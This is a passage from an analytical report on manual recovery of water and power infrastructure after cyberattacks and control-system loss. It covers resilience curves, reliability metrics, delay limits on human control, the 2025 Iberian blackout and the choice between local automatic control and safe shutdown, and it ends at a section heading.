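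A tower also supplies pressure without any pump, power or computer. Each metre of height adds about a tenth of a bar, so water standing 30 metres above the street arrives at about 3 bar. A tank at ground level can hold as much water, but it supplies no pressure if its pump stops. Pressure is often the limiting factor because, as the FBI and EPA point out, untreated groundwater may seep into the pipes once pressure falls. Whatever storage served the north of Clayton County did not keep the pressure up for three hours.

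In a sewer system, by contrast, the buffer is empty space, and when a lift station stops, the pipes behind it fill. Thompson said sewage could have reached basements if Plymouth's stations had not been pumping and nobody had found out quickly. The time before sewage backs up is the empty volume divided by the inflow, so heavy rain can shorten it.

Stored water helps only while it stays connected to the pipes. The Minnesota Star Tribune's *'Perfect storm' led to Twin Cities suburban boil water advisory* describes a failure in the Minneapolis suburbs that involved no attack. A computer problem in Golden Valley stopped the water systems of neighbouring cities from communicating, and two water towers closed off as a precaution. A third tower in New Hope, the usual backup, was out of service for planned maintenance. Three cities advised residents to boil their water. A utility that relies on a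 tower therefore needs to know what its valves do when they lose their signal, and whether a crew can open them by hand.

### Why similar attacks had different effects

According to the FBI and EPA, the harm to a utility depended on whether the PLC monitored or controlled equipment, the PLC's model, the function it supported, and whether the utility could switch to manual operation.

Plymouth and Braham were affected differently largely because Plymouth mostly lost readings, while Braham lost the controls of its only treatment plant. The equipment's function matters because a town notices a stopped well much sooner than a pressure gauge that has stopped reporting. The agencies give no reason why the 1100 and 1400 models should fare differently. However, CISA refers owners of the 1400 to special instructions from Rockwell for regaining access when the password is unknown, so recovery from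 a lockout may have differed between the two.

The notice doesn't rank the four factors or give the number of utilities it draws on. An engineer can't tell from it whether a utility with manual controls and a badly placed PLC does better than one with a well-placed PLC and no manual controls.

CSIS's *The Cyberattacks on the U.S Water Sector and the Iran Question*, a commentary separate from the mapping, argues that Minnesota and other states prevented severe effects such as flooding or contamination by turning quickly to manual overrides and backup water. This is plausible for Braham, where workers took over the pump while the tower still had water. But the claim is too strong in general, because utilities reported flooding to the FBI. The commentary also calls the attacks basic and opportunistic, and a basic attack might have done little harm even to utilities that responded slowly.

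It is also hard to tell how much the crew's skill and how much the water in the tower kept Braham supplied. If the tower had been empty, the same crew working at the same speed would have left the town without water for a couple of hours, and observers would have judged its manual capacity less favorably. The Clayton County crew worked through the night and finished in three hours, which is not a poor performance.

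Nearby Coweta County would make a better comparison with Clayton, since it also lost contact with its PLCs. WSB-TV reports that the Coweta authority shut down its automatic system as a precaution and switched to manual operation. An investigator comparing the two would need to know what each controller ran and how much storage each area had.

The evidence also comes mainly from the utilities themselves. Cities have good reason to reassure residents, and their statements use "manual operation" for anything from throwing a switch to driving past a pumping station. Two days after the Minnesota attacks, only four of the estimated 30 affected systems were publicly known (Carlson, 2026, *Cyberattacks highlight risks to Minnesota drinking water systems*). The FBI and EPA do not name the utilities that flooded, so some of the worst cases may be missing from any comparison. CSIS graded the Georgia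 attack as medium and every other attack as medium-low or low. Success against attacks of this kind, mostly at small systems, is weak evidence of how a big city would cope if attackers damaged its pumps.

Brandon Huston of the Minnesota Wastewater Operators Association told NPR that he had deliberately kept remote technology out of his own wastewater system because securing it would take too much time, money and expertise. His staff have no remote link to lose, but they have to find every fault on foot, as Braham's two employees now do.

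### Who carried out the attacks

US officials suspected Iran from the start because the two countries were at war, but no federal agency had publicly attributed the attacks by 12 August, when McLaughlin's report appeared. Two days earlier, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Water systems are ripe for cyberattacks, experts warn after suspected Iranian hacks* (2026) had reported that US intelligence agencies blamed Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps for the Minnesota campaign. McLaughlin found that no group had claimed responsibility, but the CSIS commentary says that CyberAv3ngers, a group with suspected links to the Guard Corps, had done so. The group may have made its claim after McLaughlin's report. The claim is weak evidence because, as the commentary notes, Iranian groups exaggerate their attacks for effect.

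In November, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told a House committee in writing that Iranian state-sponsored groups had targeted US infrastructure since the war began, and he named water among the sectors at risk, according to Report's *US warns of increased Iranian cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026). The article does not connect his testimony to the July attacks. NDTV's *Iran Dials Up Cyber Attack Pressure, Targets Supermarkets, Water Systems*, which draws on a Wall Street Journal report, describes the lockouts at Midwestern water stations only as suspected Iranian work.

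For a utility, the attackers' intentions matter more than their nationality. Small Wars Journal suggests the damage was low either because Iran held back to send a warning or because this was about the limit of what it could do. If the attackers held back, the July recoveries are weaker evidence of how utilities would manage next time.

Attackers' methods appear to be improving. ThreatRoundup's *CyberAv3ngers Built an 18-Month Toolkit to Rewire US Water PLCs* (2026) summarises research published on 30 November by Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat-research team. In 2023 CyberAv3ngers was putting slogans on operators' screens. Unit 42 now describes the group copying project files from exposed PLCs, rewriting their control logic and falsifying the values that operators see.

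A false reading would have made Braham's response that morning much harder, because the first warning might have been a call from a customer with no water. Plymouth's crews were still making manual checks a week after the attack, although the screens were working again.

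## Measuring how long recovery takes

Braham's two-hour recovery time probably starts at discovery, while Kyivoblenergo's three and a half hours start with the intrusion. Neither figure measures how many customers had regained service halfway through. Engineers avoid these problems by drawing a resilience curve, a graph of the service delivered over time from the disturbance to full recovery.

### Drawing the curve

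Put time along the bottom and service up the side, and suppose an attacker opens a distribution company's breakers. The line starts level, at normal service. At time t₀ the first breaker opens and the line begins to fall, reaching its lowest point at t₁. It then runs flat, in a degraded plateau, while operators work out what has happened and crews drive to the first substations. At t₂ a crew reconnects the first customers, and the line climbs until everybody has power again at t₃. The lost service is the area between the normal level and the actual one:

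lost service = ∫ (normal service − actual service) dt, from t₀ to t₃

If the vertical axis counts customers with power, the area comes out in customer-hours. If it shows megawatts, the area is in megawatt-hours.

Choosing what to put on that axis is difficult. Poulin and Kane (2021), in *Infrastructure Resilience Curves*, reviewed 273 publications and concluded that researchers had not thought enough about what "performance" means, or about comparing curves by summary numbers. In Clayton County, a curve of water pressure would end about a day before a curve of safe drinking water, because the boil-water advice lasted longer than the low pressure.

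The normal level of service also changes over the day. People use less power at 3 a.m. than at 6 p.m., so a utility that measures recovery in megawatt-hours has to estimate how much its customers would have used without the failure. Counting customers with power restored avoids this estimate but gives a hospital the same weight as a holiday cottage.

### From the triangle to the trapezoid

The curve goes back to a 2003 paper by Bruneau and others on how communities withstand earthquakes. They tracked Q(t), the quality of an infrastructure's service as a percentage of normal, and measured the loss as the area between Q(t) and 100%. In its simplest form the curve is a triangle. Service drops at once and then recovers in a straight line, so the loss is half the depth of the drop multiplied by the recovery time. This shape suits an earthquake, which does its damage in a minute or so, if repairs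 start to restore service immediately. *Unraveling Fundamental Properties of Power System Resilience Curves using Unsupervised Machine Learning* (2023) calls the triangle simplistic and says researchers have tested such shapes against few real outages.

Panteli, Mancarella and others proposed a trapezoid in 2017, which leaves room for a gradual fall and a plateau. They described it with four measures. Speed is how fast service falls, depth is how far it falls, duration is how long it stays at the bottom, and promptness is how fast it comes back. With straight sides, the area is:

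lost service = depth × (½ × time to fall + plateau + ½ × time to recover)

For manual recovery, the measures that matter most are duration, which is how long service stays at its lowest level, and promptness, which is how quickly it then recovers. The attacker and the layout of the network largely determine how fast and how far service falls. Staff can shorten the duration by finding the fault sooner and improve promptness by working faster. Damage also affects both measures, since even a skilled crew will be slow if it has to replace a burnt-out transformer.

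### A worked example

Suppose 225,000 customers, the number cut off in Ukraine in 2015, all lose power at the same moment (the timings are invented). Nobody gets power back for an hour. Crews then reconnect 45,000 customers an hour for five hours.

- Plateau: 225,000 × 1 = 225,000 customer-hours
- Recovery: ½ × 225,000 × 5 = 562,500 customer-hours
- Total: 787,500 customer-hours, or 3.5 hours for each customer

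The 3.5 hours is an average, with the first customers reconnected after one hour and the last after six. A triangle drawn over the same six hours would undercount the outage by 112,500 customer-hours because it assumes that reconnection starts immediately.

Suppose the crews work at half the rate, because there are fewer of them or each switching job takes longer. The recovery then lasts ten hours, and the loss is 225,000 + ½ × 225,000 × 10 = 1,350,000 customer-hours, or 6 hours per customer. The loss rises by about 70 per cent rather than doubling, because the plateau has not changed.

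In this example, shortening the plateau by an hour saves 225,000 customer-hours, while shortening the recovery by an hour saves half as many. An hour spent deciding whether to send crews therefore adds as many customer-hours as two extra hours of work once they have started.

### What the usual measures hide

Utilities seldom publish resilience curves. Most report two averages instead, the System Average Interruption Duration Index (SAIDI) and the Customer Average Interruption Duration Index (CAIDI):

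SAIDI = customer-minutes of interruption in a year ÷ customers served

CAIDI = customer-minutes of interruption ÷ number of customer interruptions

Maintenance engineers also use mean time to repair, which is the total time spent on repairs divided by the number of repairs. If the company in the example serves 1.5 million customers, the measures have the following values.

| Measure | Full rate | Half rate | What it hides |
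|---|---|---|---|
| Time to last reconnection | 6 hours | 11 hours | How many customers had power earlier |
| Customer-hours lost | 787,500 | 1,350,000 | Who waited longest |
| Addition to the year's SAIDI | 31.5 minutes | 54 minutes | How long the affected customers waited |
| CAIDI for the event | 210 minutes | 360 minutes | How many customers lost power |
| Mean time to repair | Undefined | Undefined | Any outage in which nothing broke |

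SAIDI also leaves out many of the worst days. Utilities set a threshold from the previous five years of daily figures and analyse any day that exceeds it separately, as a "major event day". Under USDA's *UEP Bulletin 1730A 119*, written for rural electricity suppliers, an interruption that lasts several days counts entirely on the day it began, so excluding that one day can remove a week-long blackout from the ordinary SAIDI.

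Excluding major event days can change SAIDI a lot. Inter-County Energy, a Kentucky utility, had a 2008 SAIDI of about 97 minutes without four such days and about 183 minutes with them, according to its annual report (Graham, 2009). *Motion in Compliance* (2025), a filing with Puerto Rico's energy regulator, reports that 37 days were excluded from one year's figure because of Hurricane Fiona, and argues that the next year's SAIDI was therefore not a fair sign of decline. T&D World's *Understanding Distribution Reliability Metrics* warns that utilities have some leeway in defining major event days, which makes their figures hard to compare. An attack as large as the one in 2015 would very probably count as a major event, so a utility's published SAIDI gives almost no idea of how it would cope with one.

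CAIDI, the average length of a customer interruption, can improve when a utility loses its remote control, because it counts only interruptions longer than five minutes. Suppose a fault cuts off 1,000 customers. A dispatcher reconnects 600 of them remotely in two minutes, and the other 400 wait two hours for a repair. CAIDI is 120 minutes, because the 600 do not count. Without remote control, a crew takes 40 minutes to drive to the switch and reconnect the 600. Their interruptions now count, so CAIDI falls to 72 minutes, even though customers lose about 50% more service time in total.

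Mean time to repair measures how long equipment takes to fix, which can differ from how long customers are without power. In the Ukraine blackout, crews had working breakers to close and hardly anything to repair. The measure would have included the wait for new converters, but customers had power during nearly all of it. Organisations also differ on whether to count from when the part fails or when a technician begins work, and at an unstaffed site the time between the two can be most of the outage.

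Putting the major event days back into SAIDI lets a few huge events dominate the index. In *Quantifying resilience for distribution system customers with SALEDI*, Ahmad and Dobson (2026) examined outage records from five US utilities. At one of them, the largest event caused about 7,000 times as many customer minutes without power as the smallest event the study classed as large. They propose an index, SALEDI, that adds up the logarithms of the large events' sizes, which makes it stable enough to calculate from a few years of data.

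SALEDI is useful for following a utility over time, but one slow manual recovery would barely change it. In the worked example, halving the crews' rate multiplies the loss by 1.71, which raises its logarithm by only 0.54, whereas the index ranged from 27 to 135 at the five utilities. To judge how well people can take over, a planner has to look at the curve for the single event.

### How restoration proceeds in real outages

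Resilience curves from real storms are seldom trapezoids. Carrington, Dobson and Wang (2020), in *Extracting resilience metrics from distribution utility data*, used five years of records from one US distribution utility and split each curve into running totals of outages and restorations. The gap between the totals is the number of components still out. On average, the two processes overlapped for 61 per cent of the time in events with 10 to 20 outages and 95 per cent in events with 1,000 to 2,000. Crews were reconnecting some lines while the storm was still bringing down others, so the curves had hardly any plateau.

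An attack like the one in 2015 should fit the trapezoid better. The breakers opened within about half an hour, probably before most crews had reached a substation, and the damage then stopped. Outages and restorations would overlap again if an intruder kept reopening breakers.

The steady climb in the worked example has some support. In *Typical models of the distribution system restoration process*, Ahmad and Dobson (2026) fitted curves to records from four US utilities and found that a constant rate of restoration was a defensible approximation for many events of 30 or more outages, but two of the utilities had fewer than 20 such events. A curve with slightly more restorations early on fitted better, and Ahmad and Dobson suggest that crews and automatic equipment deal with the easy cases first. At one utility, the average restoration came 40 per cent of the way through the process. If the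 worked example followed that pattern, the average wait would drop from 3.5 hours to 3, assuming that each restoration reconnects about the same number of customers.

The one-hour plateau looks optimistic by comparison. For events with at least 10 outages, the fitted average time to the first restoration ranged from about an hour and a half to just over two hours, even though the control rooms were presumably working. But most of those crews had something to repair, which a crew that finds a sound breaker would not.

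Larger events take longer to recover from, but beyond a certain size, duration grows more slowly than the number of outages. Ahmad and Dobson report that duration grows faster than the number of outages, but their fitted values support this only for small events, up to about 10 outages at three of the utilities and about 33 at the fourth. At one utility, their formula gives a median of about 7 hours for 10 outages and 41 hours for 100, so ten times the outages take about six times as long. Carrington and colleagues found nearly the same ratio, though the outage counts suggest that both studies used data from this utility. Bigger events attract more crews, which would explain the pattern. A utility cannot rely on extra crews from its neighbours if the same attack has also hit them.

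The end of a recovery is the least reliable part to measure. Dobson and Ekisheva (2022), in *How long is a resilience event in a transmission system?*, studied 352 events on the North American transmission grid between 2015 and 2021. Restoration slowed greatly towards the end, and some restorations took up to a year. Transmission grids have spare routes, so restoring the last line may make no difference to any customer. Dobson and Ekisheva recommend measuring the time until 90 or 95 per cent of the equipment is back, rather than all of it.

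### Separating manual capacity from damage

No published recovery curve seems to separate the effect of what people can do by hand from the effect of how much was damaged. The models in *Data-driven quantification and visualization of resilience metrics of power distribution system* (2025) estimate restoration time from the number of outages and the weather zone, but don't account for whether remote control was working. According to *Multidimensional Resilience for Electrical Power Systems* (2026), a review of the field, studies of service restoration assume that central coordination is available. They leave out the case that matters here, in which damage to communications leaves operators with a fragmented view of the grid.

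*Resiliency metrics quantifying emergency response in a distribution system* (Pandey, Kandaperumal and colleagues, 2025) reports crew-hours as well as customer-hours for nine storms. Two of the storms each caused just under 1,130 outages and took about 49,500 crew-hours to clear, but the average customer waited 3.4 hours in one and 5.2 hours in the other. The paper attributes the shorter wait to crews working faster. Harder repairs or blocked roads in the second storm could also explain the difference, and the totals don't show which explanation is right.

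To estimate the effect of 10 per cent more crews, the same paper assumes that each restoration would have taken 10 per cent less time. The paper acknowledges that this assumption is untested. Extra crews help little if they are all waiting for one dispatcher to answer the telephone, which is a likely bottleneck without SCADA.

The 2015 attack is close to a natural experiment because the breakers crews had to close were undamaged. But the published accounts give only start and finish times, not how many customers were still without power in between. Kyivoblenergo's 80,000 customers lost at most about 275,000 customer-hours, or half that if crews reconnected them at an even rate from the start. A utility could get better data by timing its own crews in drills at undamaged substations, where any delay would come from travel, communication or skill.

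### Drawing a second curve for control

A service curve also ends too early. For the Ukrainian companies it would leave out the months without remote control, and for Plymouth it would show no loss. Plotting control capability as a second line on the same time axis would show both losses.

One workable way to measure recovery is to track over time the share of sites that the control room can see and command, and whose readings and settings staff have checked. A substation where someone on site has to work the breakers counts as lost, even if all its customers have power, because counting it as recovered would hide the labour that keeps the service going. A site should also count as lost if its screen has come back but its controller might still hold an intruder's program.

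The control curve may fall more than once. *Enhancing Cyber-Resiliency of DER-based SmartGrid* (2023), a survey of research on grids with many small generators, compares recovery from cyberattacks with recovery from natural disasters. After an attack, operators also have to rebuild communications and remove malware, and the attacker may strike again after noticing the repairs.

The recovery of control and the recovery of service also affect each other. Service returns more slowly while control is down, because remotely controlled switches depend on wireless links that a disaster can damage. *Boost Distribution System Restoration with Emergency Communication Vehicles Considering Cyber-Physical Interdependence* (2021) finds that earlier studies did not fully model this dependence during restoration.

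While the control curve stays low, each new fault causes more lost customer-hours than it normally would. Suppose the company in the worked example has 20 ordinary faults a month, each cutting off 2,000 customers, and that the lack of remote control adds an hour to each one (again, the numbers are invented). That adds 40,000 lost customer-hours a month, or 400,000 after ten months, about half the loss from the blackout. One bad storm in that period could add far more. The company would record all of these losses as ordinary faults and bad weather, with nothing to connect them to the attack.

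## Deciding which functions a person can run

The Ukrainian companies could operate breakers by hand for most of a year because a breaker stays where a crew sets it. Much other equipment does not stay as it was set. Grid frequency drifts whenever generation and demand differ, and some processes move away from their target faster the further they are from it. A planner can estimate in advance whether a person could control a process, based on how fast it changes and how many actions must be coordinated.

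### The delay test

In some processes, the error, or distance from the target, grows in proportion to its own size. It doubles in 0.69 ÷ p, where p is the growth rate. If p is 0.1 per second, the error grows by about 10 per cent each second and doubles in about seven seconds.

The simplest way to control such a process is to push back in proportion to the error, which engineers call proportional control. A controller that reacts after a delay T is pushing against the error as it was T seconds ago:

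rate of change of error = p × (error now) − k × (error T seconds ago)

Here k is the strength of the push. It has to be greater than p, or the error keeps growing. But if k is too large, the controller overshoots. When the error reaches zero, the controller goes on pushing for another T seconds against an error that no longer exists, which drives the process off in the other direction, and each swing is larger than the last. The push must therefore be neither too weak nor too strong. As the delay gets longer, the range of pushes that work gets narrower, and it closes completely when T reaches 1 ÷ p. Simple proportional control can stabilise the process only if

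p × T < 1.

The correction has to arrive before the error grows to about 2.7 times its original size, which takes roughly one and a half doubling times.

*Stabilization of nonautonomous linear parabolic equations with inputs subject to time-delay* (Kunisch and Rodrigues, 2025) proves this limit and gives the longest delay that a push of strength k can tolerate, arccos(p/k) ÷ √(k² − p²). A push 10 per cent stronger than the minimum tolerates a delay of 0.94 ÷ p, one at twice the minimum tolerates 0.60 ÷ p, and one at five times the minimum tolerates 0.28 ÷ p. Only the weakest pushes get close to the limit, and they take a very long time to reduce the error, so a planner should want p × T well below 1.

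Suppose that a voltage error on a stressed part of the grid doubles every 30 seconds (an invented figure). Then 1 ÷ p, where p is the error's growth rate, is about 43 seconds. A dispatcher who reads a screen and clicks within a delay T of 10 seconds has a p × T of 0.23 and can probably control the error. If remote control is lost, the same dispatcher has to telephone a substation and wait for somebody to throw a switch. If this takes 90 seconds in all, p × T is 2.1 and nobody can control the error, however skilled they are.

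The delay T affects every correction a person makes after taking over, while takeover time occurs only once. A pilot with a hand on the stick has a takeover time near zero but may still fail the delay test.

People can do a little better than proportional control because they anticipate. Kunisch and Rodrigues design a controller that acts on a prediction of where the process will be when the correction takes effect, and it can work beyond the limit. But the prediction also multiplies any error in the reading, by about seven when p × T is 2. This makes the method poorly suited to an operator who has just lost SCADA and is not sure the meters are right.

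Pumps and valves can also counteract errors only up to a certain size. Once an error exceeds that limit, the process runs away even if the operator's timing is perfect. The buffer time is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings left before the limit. An error that starts at a sixteenth of the limit and doubles every 30 seconds leaves two minutes. Catching it at half that size adds only 30 seconds, so earlier alarms help less with this kind of process than with a draining tank.

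### An aircraft that a pilot cannot hold

The clearest worked case is the X-29, a research aircraft with forward-swept wings, which the control engineer Gunter Stein described in a 1989 lecture published as *Respect the Unstable* (Stein, 2003). Its lift acts ahead of its centre of gravity, so when the nose rises, the lift pushes it up further. At some speeds the growth rate p is as high as 6 per second, so an error doubles in about 0.12 seconds.

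If a pilot needs 0.2 to 0.3 seconds to notice a change and move the stick, p × T is between 1.2 and 1.8, and the error grows to three to six times its size before the pilot's correction begins. The test is approximate here because part of the aircraft's motion dies away by itself, and a pilot responds to how fast the nose is moving as well as where it points. Stein concludes that nobody can expect a pilot to fly the aircraft without automatic help, "at least for very long".

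Stein reached the same conclusion by a different method. He assumed that a person can control well up to about two cycles a second, and he compared the aircraft to a stick balanced on the hand, for which p = √(g ÷ length). A four-foot broomstick has a p of 2.8 per second, and most people can balance one. The X-29 corresponds to a one-foot stick. Stein calculated that the difficulty rises steeply for sticks shorter than about a foot and a half. At that length, 1 ÷ p is 0.22 seconds, which is about a person's reaction time, so the two methods agree.

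A function that is too fast for people may also be hard for a machine. Stein's rule of thumb is that a controller should respond faithfully to changes at least ten times as fast as p. The X-29's airframe and computers managed less than seven times, and the aircraft flew only because it had special relief from the usual stability specification.

### Frequency, faults and surge

Most infrastructure does not behave like the X-29. Grid frequency after the loss of a power station falls at a roughly steady rate, at least to begin with, so a planner can compare takeover time with buffer time directly. The rate depends on the inertia constant, the number of seconds for which the energy stored in the spinning generators could supply their full output:

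rate of fall = share of supply lost × normal frequency ÷ (2 × inertia constant)

On a 50 Hz grid with an inertia constant of 4 seconds, losing 5 per cent of supply lowers the frequency by 0.05 × 50 ÷ 8, or about 0.31 Hz per second. The frequency reaches 49 Hz in about 3 seconds, or 1.6 seconds with half the inertia, and at that point grids in continental Europe start disconnecting customers automatically. These figures ignore all automatic response to show what a person could do alone, and 3 seconds is too short to telephone a power station.

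A US Department of Defense facilities manual gives a similar example for a site that runs its own generators. With 120 MW of load on 100 MW of generation, the frequency drops from 60 Hz to 58 Hz in 1.65 seconds, so the site needs equipment that disconnects at least 20 MW of load within that time.

In a normal grid, generators raise their output automatically when frequency falls. According to a note on the 2025 Iberian blackout from the German university FAU (2025), European rules require this response to start within 2 seconds and deploy fully within 30. In the low-inertia example, the frequency would already be at 48.75 Hz after 2 seconds, so a response that just met the rule would start too late to keep customers connected. Wind and solar plants connect through electronics and do not add inertia as heavy spinning generators do. NERC's *Fast Frequency Response Concepts and BPS Reliability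 Needs* (2020) warns that the resulting faster fall in frequency calls for faster injections of energy, first in smaller grids such as those of Texas and Quebec. Operators restarting a dead grid do manage frequency partly by hand, but they choose when to add each block of load.

Relays and breakers have to act even faster, clearing a short circuit in a fraction of a second, because nearby generators speed up while it lasts and fall out of step with the rest of the grid if it lasts too long.

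Surge in a gas compressor is about as quick. When the flow through the machine drops too low for the pressure it is working against, gas rushes backwards through it, often repeatedly, and can wreck the bearings and seals. The reversal takes a fraction of a second. A dedicated controller prevents it by opening a valve that sends some gas back to the inlet. An operator can't do this in time, but can leave the valve partly open all day to keep the compressor far from the danger point, though this wastes energy. Running equipment further from its limits gives people more time to act, and a company loses that time if it lets an AI system run the equipment closer to them.

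### When switching by hand was too slow

On 28 April 2025 the grids of Spain and Portugal collapsed in about a minute and a half, partly because of a function that Spain had left to people. *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a briefing from ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, calls it the first blackout in Europe to begin with voltage that was too high.

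Grid operators lower the voltage by connecting shunt reactors, which are large coils that absorb reactive power. Reactive power is the part of the power flow that affects voltage without delivering useful energy. In Spain, operators connected the reactors manually, and that morning this helped to steady the voltage until 12:32. But they had disconnected some reactors minutes before 12:32, when the voltage was briefly low, and at 12:32 only about 58 per cent of the reactors' capacity was in use.

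Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, which summarises the panel's full report, gives the sequence. Voltages began to rise at 12:32:00. At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada tripped and cut off 355 MW of generation. Nineteen seconds later 727 MW disconnected near Badajoz, and within two seconds another 928 MW disconnected across several regions. The plants had been absorbing reactive power, so each loss pushed the voltage higher and triggered the next. By 12:33:19 Spain and Portugal were losing synchronism with the rest of Europe.

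An operator who spotted the first rise had less than a minute before the first of these losses, and only seconds after that. The remaining reactors could not help in time because someone had to decide to connect them and then switch them in. The panel recommends automatic control of shunt reactors.

Manual switching does not explain the whole blackout. The panel lists several causes, including conventional power stations that absorbed less reactive power than they should have. The power engineer Bialek (2026) adds that some of the automatic equipment was also slow. Transformers that adjust their own voltage ratio wait before acting, to avoid wear from trivial changes. EPRI, the US power industry's research institute, reports that the Spanish grid had repeatedly exceeded its voltage limits before the blackout and had little automatic switching of devices such as reactors.

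A person could do this job by hand at noon but not at 12:33, so a utility that judges a function by how it behaves on an ordinary day will put it in the wrong group. The utility should plan for the fastest event it can reasonably expect.

### How long nuclear rules give operators

Nuclear regulators are cautious about relying on operators to act quickly. *Early initiation of safety systems*, a guide from the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), tells inspectors to look for plants that stay within safe limits without counting on any operator action for about 30 minutes after the instruments first show a need for protection. Operators may act sooner, and the guide covers what they may do in that half hour, but the safety case should not rely on it. ONR put a new edition of the principles behind the guide, *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), out for consultation,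 so the wording may change.

In the United States, the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions* (1984) set out tests for deciding whether a plant could leave an action to its operators or had to automate it. According to *Revision to criteria for safety-related operator actions*, a General Electric conference paper, those tests deliberately included conservative time margins. The current version, *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), also covers validating and tracking how long each manual action takes, which suggests that one calculation during design was not enough.

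Under fire guidance from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, a manual action must be both feasible and reliable. This distinction is useful well outside the nuclear industry. Suppose a crew has 30 minutes to start a pump by hand, and in ten drills it takes between 15 and 25 minutes nine times and 40 minutes once. The action is feasible, but the crew missed the time limit in one drill out of ten, even though the drills took place in daylight and everybody expected them.

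The half hour presumably includes time for operators to notice the alarm, believe it and work out what has happened before they touch anything, so it doesn't measure how fast people can move. It starts with the indication, so any time lost to falsified readings is extra. Nuclear control rooms are staffed around the clock, so a planner would have to add travel time for an unstaffed pumping station.

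### Too many actions at once

People may be unable to run even a slow function if too many of its actions depend on each other. The sociologist Charles Perrow made the best-known argument about this in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*. He called a system tightly coupled if its parts affect each other quickly, with little slack and few alternative ways to get the job done. Perrow thought such systems need central direction and rehearsed responses, because there is no time to improvise. If the parts also interact in ways nobody can foresee, the people on the spot need freedom to investigate and adapt. An organisation can't easily provide both, and Perrow concluded that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them.

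Researchers who studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control found that crews followed a strict hierarchy in routine work but let the most experienced person decide when things went wrong, whatever that person's rank. Those crews practised constantly, which a utility that loses SCADA once in twenty years does not do.

Manual operation makes Perrow's conflict worse, because it spreads people out among the sites while someone at the center still has to keep their actions consistent. How much this matters depends on the task. In Ukraine the crews could close breakers in nearly any order, because the live transmission grid absorbed the resulting changes in load. Setting the output of power stations requires much closer coordination, because each generator's correct output depends on what all the others are producing.

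The simplest check is to count the actions a function requires. Suppose a control room has to reset sixty generators by telephone, at two minutes a call. One caller needs two hours to reach them all. By the last call, the first instruction is about two hours old, and in the early morning demand may have changed a lot in that time. Four callers can finish in half an hour, but they have to agree on the total output.

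This can still work if automatic governors, which adjust each generator to hold frequency, cover the seconds and minutes between calls. Without them, no number of callers would be enough. A caller can also give each plant a schedule for the next few hours instead of a single figure.

Queues add delay even before the caller runs out of time. A dispatcher who takes two minutes over each call can handle 30 an hour. If crews call at random at an average rate of 20 an hour, standard queueing formulas give an average wait of 2 minutes. At 25 an hour the wait is 5 minutes, and at 28 it is 14. A dispatcher who seems to be coping can therefore fall far behind after a few extra calls, and each minute of waiting adds to the delay T for whatever the crew is trying to control.

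Separate sites can overwhelm a crew too, even when they hardly affect each other. Suppose each of Plymouth's 14 sewage lift stations needed someone to run its pumps every 40 minutes, and each visit took 20 minutes including the drive. One crew could look after two stations, so the city would need seven crews, day and night. Heavy rain that halved the filling time would double that. (The timings are invented.)

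### Three groups of functions

A planner can use these tests to sort functions into those people can run by hand, those they can run by hand while a buffer lasts, and those they can never run by hand. For the second group, the crew often has to return each time before the buffer runs out.

| Function | Time before it goes wrong | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Closing a breaker to reconnect customers on a live grid | Stays as the crew leaves it | By hand |
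| Reading levels and pressures at sites whose local controls still work | Hours or longer | By hand |
| Starting a well pump that fills a water tower | Hours | By hand while a buffer lasts |
| Running a sewage lift station | Minutes to hours, less in rain | By hand while a buffer lasts |
| Setting generator output by telephone, with governors working | Minutes to hours | By hand while a buffer lasts |
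| Holding voltage on a stressed grid | About a minute in Spain | Never by hand |
| Stopping a fall in frequency after a large loss | 1.6 to 3 seconds | Never by hand |
| Clearing a short circuit or preventing surge | Under a second | Never by hand |

Which group a function belongs in depends on the circumstances. ENTSO-E's *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026) describes how a broken wire tripped a 400-kilovolt line and an unexpected drop in generation then led, a couple of minutes later, to growing overloads on other lines. Operators with working screens might do something useful in those minutes, but those relying on telephones would probably still be finding out which line had tripped, so for them relieving an overload belongs in the last group.

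A function can change group within a single job. Stein notes that an Airbus A320 could go on cruising if all its flight computers stopped, and that the pilots could bring it down with a limited mechanical backup. The same failure just before touchdown in an automatic landing could be catastrophic. The utility has to sort each function by the worst phase of the job, or avoid that phase when it can't rely on its automatic controls.

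### Local automatic control or a safe shutdown

If people can never run a function, the plan for losing the main control system has to rely either on a second automatic controller at the site or on stopping the process safely.

Independent local control keeps the service going. It needs its own sensors and power, and it can't depend on the network that has failed. Copies of the main controller are not enough, because they can fail together. Stein puts the failure rate of even very good electronic equipment at one in 1,000 to 10,000 operating hours. With three channels that vote, control is lost only when two fail. At the lower rate, the chance of that in any one hour is about three in 100 million if the failures are independent. They are not independent if the channels share a design mistake or an intruder loads the same altered program into all three.

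The X-29 had three digital channels and three simpler analogue ones as a backup, and the Space Shuttle had a fifth computer channel that differed from its main four. Backups that differ from the main system also matter for water utilities. In the July 2026 attacks, the attackers used much the same method on two models from one manufacturer, so a spare PLC of the same model on the same network would have protected against a burnt-out circuit board but not against the attack.

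A safe shutdown is usually easier to build and test, since a device that only has to stop a machine can be very simple. But it ends the service, and restarting can take much longer than stopping. It also works only where stopping is safe. Sewage keeps flowing into a lift station after the pumps stop, and a nuclear reactor needs cooling long after its chain reaction has ended. An aircraft cannot safely stop in flight. These systems need some local control that keeps working.

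A shutdown that protects one machine can also endanger everything connected to it. In Spain, wind and solar plants disconnected to protect their equipment from high voltage, and together these disconnections brought down the grid. The panel found that some plants had tripped at lower voltages than the rules allowed, or without the delay that would let a brief spike pass. Before choosing shutdown, a planner should work out what would happen if every unit of that type stopped within the same second.

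Many systems combine the two. A compressor has a controller that prevents surge and a trip that stops the machine if the controller fails. Load shedding is a partial shutdown. At the site in the Defense Department's example, relays would cut off 20 MW of customers within 1.65 seconds and keep the other 100 MW supplied. Spain and Portugal had load-shedding schemes that activated as designed, but they were meant for falling frequency and could not stop a collapse that came from rising voltage.

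## Keeping equipment that can be switched on site

Crews can close a breaker by hand to reconnect customers only if the substation has a control that works without the failed computers. Older substations have such a control for every breaker. In newer ones, the command may pass through a touchscreen, two data networks and several small computers, and crews can bypass these only if the designer provided a way.

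### A substation with copper wires

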